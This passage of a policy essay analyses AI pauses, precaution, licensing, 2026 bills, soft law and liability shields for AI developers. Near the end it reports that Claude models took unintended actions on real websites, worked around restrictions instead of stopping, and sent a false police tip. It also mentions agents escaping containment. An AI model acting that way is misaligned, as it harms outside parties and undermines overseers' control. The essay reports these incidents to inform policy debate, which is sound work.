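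Rivalry between states makes the enforcement problem worse. The United Nations could not agree on a ban on cloning babies, even though no government had a military reason to clone them. With AI, a country that stops may fall behind a rival that does not. In *By Pausing AI, We'd Only Be Hurting Ourselves* (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen opposed that year's pause partly because he thought it would damage American national security. Marchant had said in the Carnegie Council interview that national security officials "don't want to be second to anybody" in military AI, and that international regulation of such technologies is very hard. Rivals do sometimes stop together, as the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain did when they suspended nuclear tests in 1958, but the Soviet Union resumed testing in 1961. Since a government has more reason to cheat on AI than on cloning, an agreement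 would need inspections from the start.

The drafting objection applies to AI almost unchanged. The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" names a model without specifying how to measure power. Brookings' *The problems with a moratorium on training large AI systems* asks which metric would count, who would measure it, and whether a moratorium would also cover techniques that let developers build powerful AI with less training. A limit on the computing power used in training would be precise, but those techniques would make it outdated.

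The EU's first attempt to define AI had the opposite fault. The 2021 draft of the AI Act listed so many techniques that a pocket calculator might have counted as AI, according to *Regulating scientific and technological uncertainty* (Botes, 2023). Legislators removed the list before adopting the Act, so this mistake did not last as long as the Delaney Clause.

A time limit addresses the worry about repeal, at least in principle, because a six-month pause ends unless someone renews it, whereas the Delaney Clause stayed in force until Congress acted. Cowen feared that politicians would extend a pause indefinitely, and asked what proof would be enough to let work resume. Brookings likewise expects people to disagree about the next step as the deadline approaches. A pause can also end while the danger remains.

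The 2025 call has no deadline, and scientists might never reach the consensus it requires. Herzog and Parson found the same problem in the debate over deliberately cooling the climate, where most of the eighteen moratorium proposals they identified did not state what benefit a moratorium would bring or how. They argue that the right conditions for ending a moratorium depend on its purpose, which may be to assess a risk, to take a stand in a conflict of principle, or to give negotiators time to reach a deal. The 2023 letter fits the first purpose best, so the end of its pause should depend on what researchers learn, and six months may be too short for them to learn enough.

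The possibility of unexpected benefits is a stronger argument against an open-ended ban than against a short pause, which would delay most discoveries without preventing them. Marchant has benefited from AI himself, recalling in the 2021 interview that his Apple Watch had alerted him to a heart problem the previous summer and that a doctor told him he would otherwise have died that night. But a halt to frontier training would not have stopped anyone from making that watch. It could instead delay or prevent discoveries that only the next generation of models could make, perhaps including a way to make AI safer. Unpredictability is also a reason for caution because, as Arbel and colleagues point out, developers keep finding abilities in their models that they did not plan for.

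Political capture is harder to predict for AI than for biology. Marchant and Pope worried that basic research has few public defenders and is an easy target for politicians. Frontier AI has rich companies behind it, and they can lobby against a halt or for one that keeps competitors from catching up.

### The exception for extreme risks

Marchant and Pope would allow legal prohibitions "only in extreme cases involving the most severe and unavoidable risks", and would draw them as narrowly as possible. They also discuss human extinction, and in explaining why calls for restriction had grown, they write that catastrophic risks "create a new and compelling case" for restricting some types of research.

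The possible harm from AI is severe enough to qualify, but its likelihood is disputed. Arbel and colleagues cite a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers who responded put the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment at 10% or higher. Arbel and colleagues themselves do not think a large-scale AI calamity is likely, and they consider an existential one even less likely. Marchant and Pope do not specify how likely a severe risk must be to qualify.

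"Unavoidable" is the harder condition. If testing, licensing or better safety methods could prevent a catastrophe while training continued, the risk would be avoidable and the exception would not apply. If nobody can tell whether a model is safe until it exists, and a dangerous model could escape control during training, only a halt would avoid the risk. Experts disagree about which case describes AI. Supporters of a halt therefore must show both that the danger is grave and that weaker measures would fail.

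Marchant and Pope also do not explain who should decide whether a case is extreme. They distrust legislatures, but normally only a legislature could enact such a ban. Their exception is therefore open to much the same complaint about vagueness that Marchant makes against the precautionary principle.

In the United States, judges might decide whether a ban or pause can stand. Marchant and Pope call constitutional protection for research "untested and highly uncertain". More recently, the American Enterprise Institute's *Would it even be constitutional to pause AI* pointed to a federal appeals court ruling that the First Amendment protects computer source code, which might limit a pause. The institute adds that Congress or the president might still have ways to impose one. The Biden administration had already used the Defense Production Act, which gives the president emergency powers over industry,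 to make developers of the most powerful systems share their safety test results.

### The case for precaution

Arbel, Tokson and Lin argue for precaution without a ban. They want the government to regulate AI "as a technology", starting during research and development, instead of regulating only particular uses such as hiring or lending. They argue that a general-purpose model has too many uses for regulators to police one at a time, and that some dangers come from the model itself. A company would need a licence before developing a new system, and regulators would oversee its design, training, testing and release.

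One of their examples shows why they would not wait until release. A coding error at OpenAI once reversed the sign of a model's reward, so training favoured the outputs people had rated worst. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only after training had finished. The model produced nothing worse than sexually explicit text, but a similar mistake in a far more capable system could do serious damage before anyone could review it.

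Arbel and colleagues argue that nobody can put reliable probabilities on AI's benefits or its catastrophes, so they recommend the maximin rule, which compares policies only by their worst outcomes. They cite Sunstein in support, who criticized the precautionary principle but suggested recasting it as an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for cases where nobody can assign probabilities. They also argue that avoiding extinction may justify giving up very large benefits, and that later generations could still choose to speed up AI development.

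Maximin gives a clear answer only if caution has a better worst case. Suppose the worst outcome without regulation is extinction caused by AI, and the worst outcome with it is extinction in a pandemic that more advanced AI would have stopped. The two policies then rank equally under maximin, however unlikely the pandemic is. Arbel and colleagues reply that governments could relax the rules in an emergency. They answer the objection that it might then be too late to develop the necessary AI by arguing that a marginal gain in readiness for uncertain threats cannot justify having no regulation at all. This is sensible, but they are weighing one chance against another, which maximin was supposed to make unnecessary. Their case for licensing is stronger as a judgement about which danger is more plausible.

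Licensing is also less drastic than a halt, so the 2009 objections apply to it with less force. A regulator can approve a beneficial system and revise its tests without waiting for Congress. But this gives officials more discretion, which Marchant warns against in his critique of the precautionary principle. A fixed prohibition like the Delaney Clause limits that discretion but becomes outdated.

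In *Regulating the Risks of AI* (2023), Kaminski explains how precaution differs from most existing AI law. Under risk regulation, in the narrower sense common among legal scholars, regulators assume that people will use a technology. They measure its harms, reduce them and accept the rest in exchange for its benefits. Precaution instead lets regulators keep a technology off the market until its maker shows that it is safe. Kaminski notes that the United States does this with new medicines and nuclear reactors, although American policymakers often treat precaution as a European approach.

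The AI Act mostly follows the first approach. It bans a few uses, which is precautionary, but lets companies sell "high-risk" systems if they meet requirements for testing, documentation and monitoring. Kaminski, writing about the draft, traces its structure to EU product safety law, but AEI's *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024) treats the Act as a product of the precautionary principle, citing the testing that high-risk systems must undergo before sale. Kaminski's description fits better, because the Act lets most makers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, whereas a drug company must wait for a regulator's approval. Botes, who favours the precautionary principle where AI and genomics overlap, criticises the draft for relying on risk tiers instead. If the AI Act failed, that would therefore be weak evidence against precaution.

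Kaminski thinks risk regulation also has a weakness. It works best on harms that regulators can measure, but complex systems such as AI are prone to rare, very large failures that nobody can predict in detail. Arbel and colleagues are most concerned about these failures.

### Proposals from 2026

By December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed several bills that go further than the AI Act, though none is law (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, December 2026). Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require government approval before a company released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI want laboratories to agree among themselves on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, and to pass each limit only after showing that their safeguards are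 adequate (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026).

| Proposal | What it would restrict | Who would decide whether to proceed |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter (2023) | Training systems more powerful than GPT-4, for at least six months | Laboratories, or governments if laboratories failed to agree |
| Superintelligence statement (2025) | Developing superintelligence | Scientists, by broad consensus |
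| MONITOR Act (2026) | Releasing advanced models | A federal regulator |
| SAFE AI Act (2026 draft) | The speed at which capabilities grow | The federal government |
| Altman and Brockman (2026) | How far AI exceeds human ability | Laboratories, by agreement |

The MONITOR Act fits Marchant and Pope's advice best, because it would control what leaves the laboratory without forbidding research. It is also precautionary in Kaminski's sense, since it would treat models much as American law treats new drugs. Marchant would therefore probably object, as he and Mossman did about drug approval, that delay can lead to deaths. Arbel and colleagues would probably consider approval at release too late, because a serious error can happen during training.

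The SAFE AI Act would cover research and development, so more of the 2009 objections apply. Most of its measures would start after 18 months, three times as long as the pause requested in the 2023 letter. That delay supports Marchant's complaint that statutes become obsolete, although a law that let a regulator set the exact limits would become outdated more slowly than one that specified them itself.

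Altman and Brockman's plan is voluntary, so it avoids the difficulties of legislation, but it still has to define what it limits. They suggest using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, a rival laboratory, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. He also expected a perplexity limit to push laboratories towards reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its outputs. A laboratory could then stay within the limit while its models became more capable, much as the state cloning bills would have left Dolly's technique legal.

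## Soft law and liability: what Marchant proposes for AI

Altman and Brockman's plan is a form of soft law, which Marchant has recommended for AI since at least 2019. He bases this recommendation on the pacing problem, which arises when a technology changes faster than the law that governs it. He co-edited a book on the problem in 2011.

### Why Marchant expects the law to lag

Marchant (2019), in *“Soft Law” Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, gives several reasons besides speed why AI is hard to regulate. AI is used in so many industries that no single agency can oversee it. Some of its risks fall outside every agency's authority, including job losses, biased algorithms and existential danger from a future superintelligence. Governments also hesitate to burden their own companies while competing with other countries. Marchant supported regulating particular uses of AI where feasible,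 but he expected no comprehensive regulation "for some time" unless a disaster provoked a drastic and poorly suited response. That forecast has held for the United States but fits Europe less well, since legislators there adopted the AI Act in 2024 without such a disaster.

In *Regulating Machine Learning*, Marchant (2023) adds a problem specific to systems that learn from data. A regulator who approves a medical device normally assumes it will stay the same, but a learning system can keep changing after approval. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved more than 500 devices that use AI. It tested a more flexible "pre-certification" programme for complex software, but concluded in 2022 that its existing statute did not allow the programme. Marchant treats this as a clear case of an outdated statute blocking a new approach. It is good evidence that Congress is slow, but it counts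 less against regulators, because the FDA had recognised the problem and designed a response.

### What soft law includes and where it fails

Marchant's list of soft law includes private standards, professional guidelines, codes of conduct, statements of principle, certification programmes, partnerships between government and industry, and even ethical rules programmed into a machine. The people who write such measures can revise them quickly, try several at once, and apply them across borders.

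Marchant calls soft law a "second best solution" and concedes serious weaknesses. Only responsible companies comply, and some companies adopt a code just to look as if they are dealing with a problem. The wording is often too vague for anyone to measure compliance. Soft law also reassures the public less than government regulation does.

Marchant and his colleague Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez tested these worries on 634 AI soft law programmes. He reported in his Carnegie Council essay that about two-thirds had no public mechanism to ensure that the programme's commitments were met. The more effective programmes had credible indirect enforcement, and people saw them as legitimate. His example of indirect enforcement is stem cell research, where leading journals publish only work that follows agreed standards.

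He also admits in the essay that AI is a harder case. Companies readily follow a standard that makes their products work together, but following AI guidelines may mean giving up profits, for instance by not using manipulative techniques or by delaying a release for safety testing.

Mueller and Yoo (2026), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, also defend voluntary standards as the most promising "second-best" approach to AI, citing the success of standards for earlier digital technologies. Marchant's distinction weakens that analogy to the extent that the earlier standards were compatibility standards, which companies had their own reasons to adopt.

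### Soft Law 2.0

Gutierrez and Marchant hoped that their database would suggest ways to make soft law more effective and credible. In Marchant and Gutierrez (2023), *Soft Law 2.0*, they offered what Marchant later described as a "tool box" of incentives and indirect enforcement. He had already listed devices of this kind in 2019:

| Who applies the pressure | How |
|---|---|
| Company boards and ethics committees | Check that staff follow the codes the company has adopted |
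| Universities | Make compliance part of annual staff evaluations or of research oversight |
| Certification bodies and business partners | Certify companies that comply, and refuse to deal with those that lack a certificate |
| Insurers | Require AI risk management as a condition of liability cover |
| Funders and journals | Refuse grants or publication to researchers who do not comply |
| Government agencies | Act against unfair or deceptive business practices |

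He also proposed a "Governance Coordinating Committee" to deal with overlapping and inconsistent programmes.

These devices would not affect everyone equally. Journals and funders can discipline academic scientists, but a company that funds its own research and doesn't need to publish it can ignore them. Insurers and large customers have more influence over such a company. The last device in the table is the most forceful, and it depends on hard law. As Marchant explained in 2023, the US Federal Trade Commission has used its statutory powers to make companies destroy algorithms that broke its rules. Enforcing soft law effectively may therefore require more legislation than the name implies.

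### Standards as swords and shields

Lawsuits can also put pressure on companies to follow soft law. In *Swords and Shields*, Marchant (2025) examines self-driving cars, for which engineering bodies have written five main safety standards. Car industry experts helped draft them, but no manufacturer has publicly committed to following any of them. Marchant wants courts to treat compliance as a "partial shield", meaning evidence that the manufacturer took reasonable care, and failure to comply as a "partial sword", meaning evidence the injured person can use against the manufacturer.

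Most American courts already admit evidence of compliance without treating it as conclusive. Pennsylvania is the exception. Its courts bar manufacturers from using compliance as a defence in strict liability cases, reasoning that these cases concern the product, not the manufacturer's conduct.

Compliance helps a company most against punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish recklessness. But courts have still allowed punitive damages where a compliant manufacturer resisted a safer design purely to save money, or knew of a remaining danger and gave no warning.

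In *Private Standards as Liability Shields*, an article in the Minnesota Journal of Law, Science and Technology, Marchant and Jordan Buckwald extend the idea to AI in general. They propose that states give companies a liability shield, which protects them from some or all lawsuits, if their AI systems conform to "recognized comprehensive risk management standards". They want to avoid a patchwork of state rules while the federal government is not regulating AI and is threatening states that do. After considering the drawbacks, they call the shields "a simple, positive step". Rubenstein (2026), in *The Myth of Inevitability*, also looks to the states while Congress fails to act, but he emphasizes the states' moral duty to protect citizens.

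The new proposal is broader than the earlier one. It also relies on a different kind of standard, since risk management standards concern how a company handles danger more than how a particular product must perform. It is less clear whether Marchant now wants stronger protection. The abstract drops "partial", but that alone does not commit him to full immunity. In his Jotwell review of *Swords and Shields*, Ronen Avraham stresses that both the sword and the shield are rebuttable. He warns that full immunity for complying with standards that manufacturers helped shape would raise more serious worries about weak deterrence and industry capture.

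### How a shield could work

A legislature that wanted a liability shield would have to choose which standards qualify, how much protection they bring and who checks compliance. Fryc's *Incentives or Obligations?* describes several state laws and bills that make these choices differently. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes certification by private bodies that the government authorises and oversees. California's SB 813, a bill backed by the nonprofit Fathom, followed a similar model, according to Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025). The Ohio Revised Code's *Chapter 1354* is an older example of a liability shield, from cybersecurity.

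| Law or proposal | What the company must do | What protection it gets | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas AI statute (2025) | Follow the US government's AI Risk Management Framework or another recognised framework | A defence against enforcement by the state | A court, if the state sues |
| Bills in Illinois, Maryland and Vermont | For developers, test and audit by industry best practice and file a data sheet | A safe harbour from product liability suits | The attorney general receives the data sheet |
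| Ball's proposal | Obtain certification | Protection from tort suits over customers' misuse | A private certifier under government oversight |
| Ohio cybersecurity law | Run a programme that "reasonably conforms" to a listed framework | A defence in tort suits over data breaches | A court |

Most of the bills Fryc examined do not specify who decides which standards qualify. A New York bill would let the attorney general designate them.

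A hypothetical case shows why the strength of the liability shield matters. A pharmacy uses an AI program to check prescriptions, and the program misses a dangerous combination of drugs. The patient sues the developer for $400,000 in compensation and $2 million in punitive damages. The developer followed a recognised risk management framework but never tested its program on this combination, which a rival's program catches.

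- **No shield statute:** In most states the developer can present its compliance as evidence of reasonable care. The patient can reply that the framework contains nothing specific about drug combinations, and some judges would exclude it for that reason. A jury could still award the $400,000. Punitive damages are unlikely unless the developer knew about the danger.
- **Partial shield:** The jury presumes that the developer took reasonable care, and the patient must overcome that presumption. The rival's program is good evidence for her. She can still win the $400,000, but her claim for punitive damages almost certainly fails.
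- **Full shield:** The judge dismisses the claim once the developer proves that it followed the framework. The patient gets nothing from the developer, even if the program was defective.

A partial shield would thus change existing law only modestly. A full shield would depart sharply from it, because courts "consistently" resist treating standards as decisive, as Hurwitz and Lu (2026) found when they surveyed reported cases in *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation*. A full shield would also turn the trial into an argument about whether the developer had followed the framework.

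That argument could be hard to settle. Marchant admits that judges and juries may struggle to tell whether a car manufacturer conforms to a technical standard, and nobody yet certifies compliance with the five car standards. He also asks, but does not answer, what should happen when standards compete, when only part of an industry adopts one, or when a manufacturer follows only two of the five.

### Marchant's own test

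Marchant is not known to have linked these proposals to his critique of the precautionary principle. *Swords and Shields* does not mention the principle, and the Carnegie Council essay mentions it only in the note about the author. He does stress that self-driving cars could save thousands of lives a year, and he calls the federal government prudent for not issuing safety standards too early, which resembles his older worry about false positives. Still, it is an inference that the proposals should be held to the standard he set for precaution.

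In 2003 Marchant tolerated ambiguity in a general policy but objected to it in a binding legal rule. In 2019 he called the vagueness of soft law for AI "inevitable and necessary" to some degree, because AI has so many uses and such an uncertain future. By that earlier standard, the vagueness is acceptable while the guidelines remain voluntary. Under a shield statute, however, a vague phrase in the guidelines could decide whether an injured person receives compensation.

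The standards also do not specify how much safety is enough, which is what Marchant and Mossman most wanted the precautionary principle to define. The engineering body SAE has been developing tests for self-driving cars, but according to a journalist whom Marchant quotes, it does not plan to define acceptable performance. The federal AI Risk Management Framework likewise leaves each organisation to decide how much risk it will tolerate.

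Federal car standards must by law rest on objective, repeatable tests and give manufacturers reasonable notice of what they require. Marchant considers these standards a poor fit for self-driving cars, whose main danger lies in situations that nobody planned for. He describes a more flexible private standard, UL 4600, under which the manufacturer writes a "safety case" that identifies hazards, argues that the car avoids them and supplies evidence. This may be better engineering, but a jury would have to judge whether the argument was good enough, without an objective test like those in the federal standards.

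Marchant has a good reply on the partial shield. Juries in negligence cases already have to decide whether a company took "reasonable care", a test at least as vague as most technical standards. A standard used as one piece of evidence can make that test more definite. The precautionary principle, by contrast, gave regulators a new reason to restrict companies without making any existing test clearer.

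The reply does not justify full protection from liability. A company can choose whether to adopt a standard, but the patient in the pharmacy case had no say in that decision and would lose her claim because of it. Ohio's wording would also leave uncertainty, because a court must decide whether a programme "reasonably" conforms. If Marchant applied his 2003 objection consistently, he would have to limit full protection to standards whose requirements an outsider could check.

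### Deterrence and industry influence

The law professor Zephyr Teachout objects to freeing AI companies from ordinary law. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), she argues that investors avoid products with high liability, and that lawsuits have forced drugmakers to disclose dangers regulators missed.

The pharmacy case illustrates the loss of deterrence. Suppose $1 million of extra testing would prevent five such injuries, which would cost patients $2 million in total. If every patient sues and 60% win, the developer expects to pay $1.2 million without the testing, so testing saves it money. If a partial shield reduces the patients' chance of winning to 40%, the expected cost falls to $800,000 and the developer has a financial reason to skip testing. A full shield reduces the expected cost to zero.

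Marchant could answer that if the standard required the extra testing, a developer that skipped it would lose the shield. The prospect of a shield might also persuade companies to adopt other precautions they now neglect, as the car manufacturers' reluctance suggests. The net effect on safety could be good or bad, but it is more likely to be good if the standard is demanding and the shield is partial.

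*The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net* (Haykel, 2025) discusses another option, a no-fault scheme that compensates victims without deciding who was to blame. Combined with a liability shield, it could compensate the patient, but it would restore deterrence only if companies' contributions rose with the harm they caused. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy* (Marcus, 2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus supports liability for AI companies but objects to using it as an argument against regulation. A full shield in a state without AI regulation would leave victims with neither liability nor regulation to protect them.

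The proposal therefore depends on who writes the standards. Hadfield and Clark (2026), in *Regulatory Markets*, warn that relying on industry for technical standards lets private actors make value choices that belong to democratic institutions. They propose that governments license private regulators and hold them to publicly chosen goals. Marchant replies that standards bodies also admit academics, officials and nonprofit groups, that they generally work by consensus, and that a plaintiff's lawyer can tell the jury when a standard favours industry. The last safeguard exists only if the shield from liability is partial. Marchant chairs the group writing a standard for the engineering society IEEE on how organisations should govern AI, so he has both direct knowledge of the process and a professional stake in such standards.

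### Voluntary promises in 2026

In June 2026 the Trump administration issued Executive Order 14409, which asks companies to submit new frontier models for federal review up to 30 days before giving trusted partners access. The review is voluntary, and the order forbids mandatory licensing. In *How AI’s Soft Law Sandcastles Can Become Hard Law Skyscrapers* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), Mingyan Liu calls the order a textbook example of soft law. She accepts that such measures can be a useful first step but fears a decade of voluntary commitments with no enforceable accountability.

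Marchant also presents soft law as an initial stopgap, and says it often leads to hard law, for example when courts hold companies liable for ignoring established principles. But his own nanotechnology example supports Liu's fear. In 2021 he recalled that people had insisted fifteen years earlier that only hard law could govern nanotechnology, but the United States still had no law specific to it. He meant this as a warning against waiting for legislation, but it also shows how long a temporary arrangement can last. A liability shield might prolong such an arrangement by giving companies a reason to resist any statute that would replace the shield.

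Evidence from autumn 2026 on whether companies restrain themselves is mixed. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend. This supports Marchant's side, because the company gave up a release though no statute required it to. But OpenAI wrote the standard, ran the tests and could have reversed its decision. One decision also cannot show what the company, or a less careful rival, would do under greater commercial pressure.

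Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes a failure of internal controls. Its Claude models took unintended actions on real websites, including some run by US government agencies, and in most cases worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic considered the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It corrected the problem and reported it voluntarily, though only after its models had affected outsiders. One model sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026).

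A shield for finished products might not have covered these incidents, since they occurred during testing and internal use. Ball's version would not have covered them either, because it protects developers only when customers misuse a model. According to LawAI, Mackenzie Arnold of the Institute for Law & AI said on a panel about AI agents that had escaped containment that companies' voluntary reports "have proven insufficient", and called for mandatory incident reporting. A reporting requirement would be hard law, but of the limited kind that Marchant has said he accepts. The pacing problem would also affect it less than a technical limit, because legislators can require companies to report serious incidents without predicting what the next model will be able to do.
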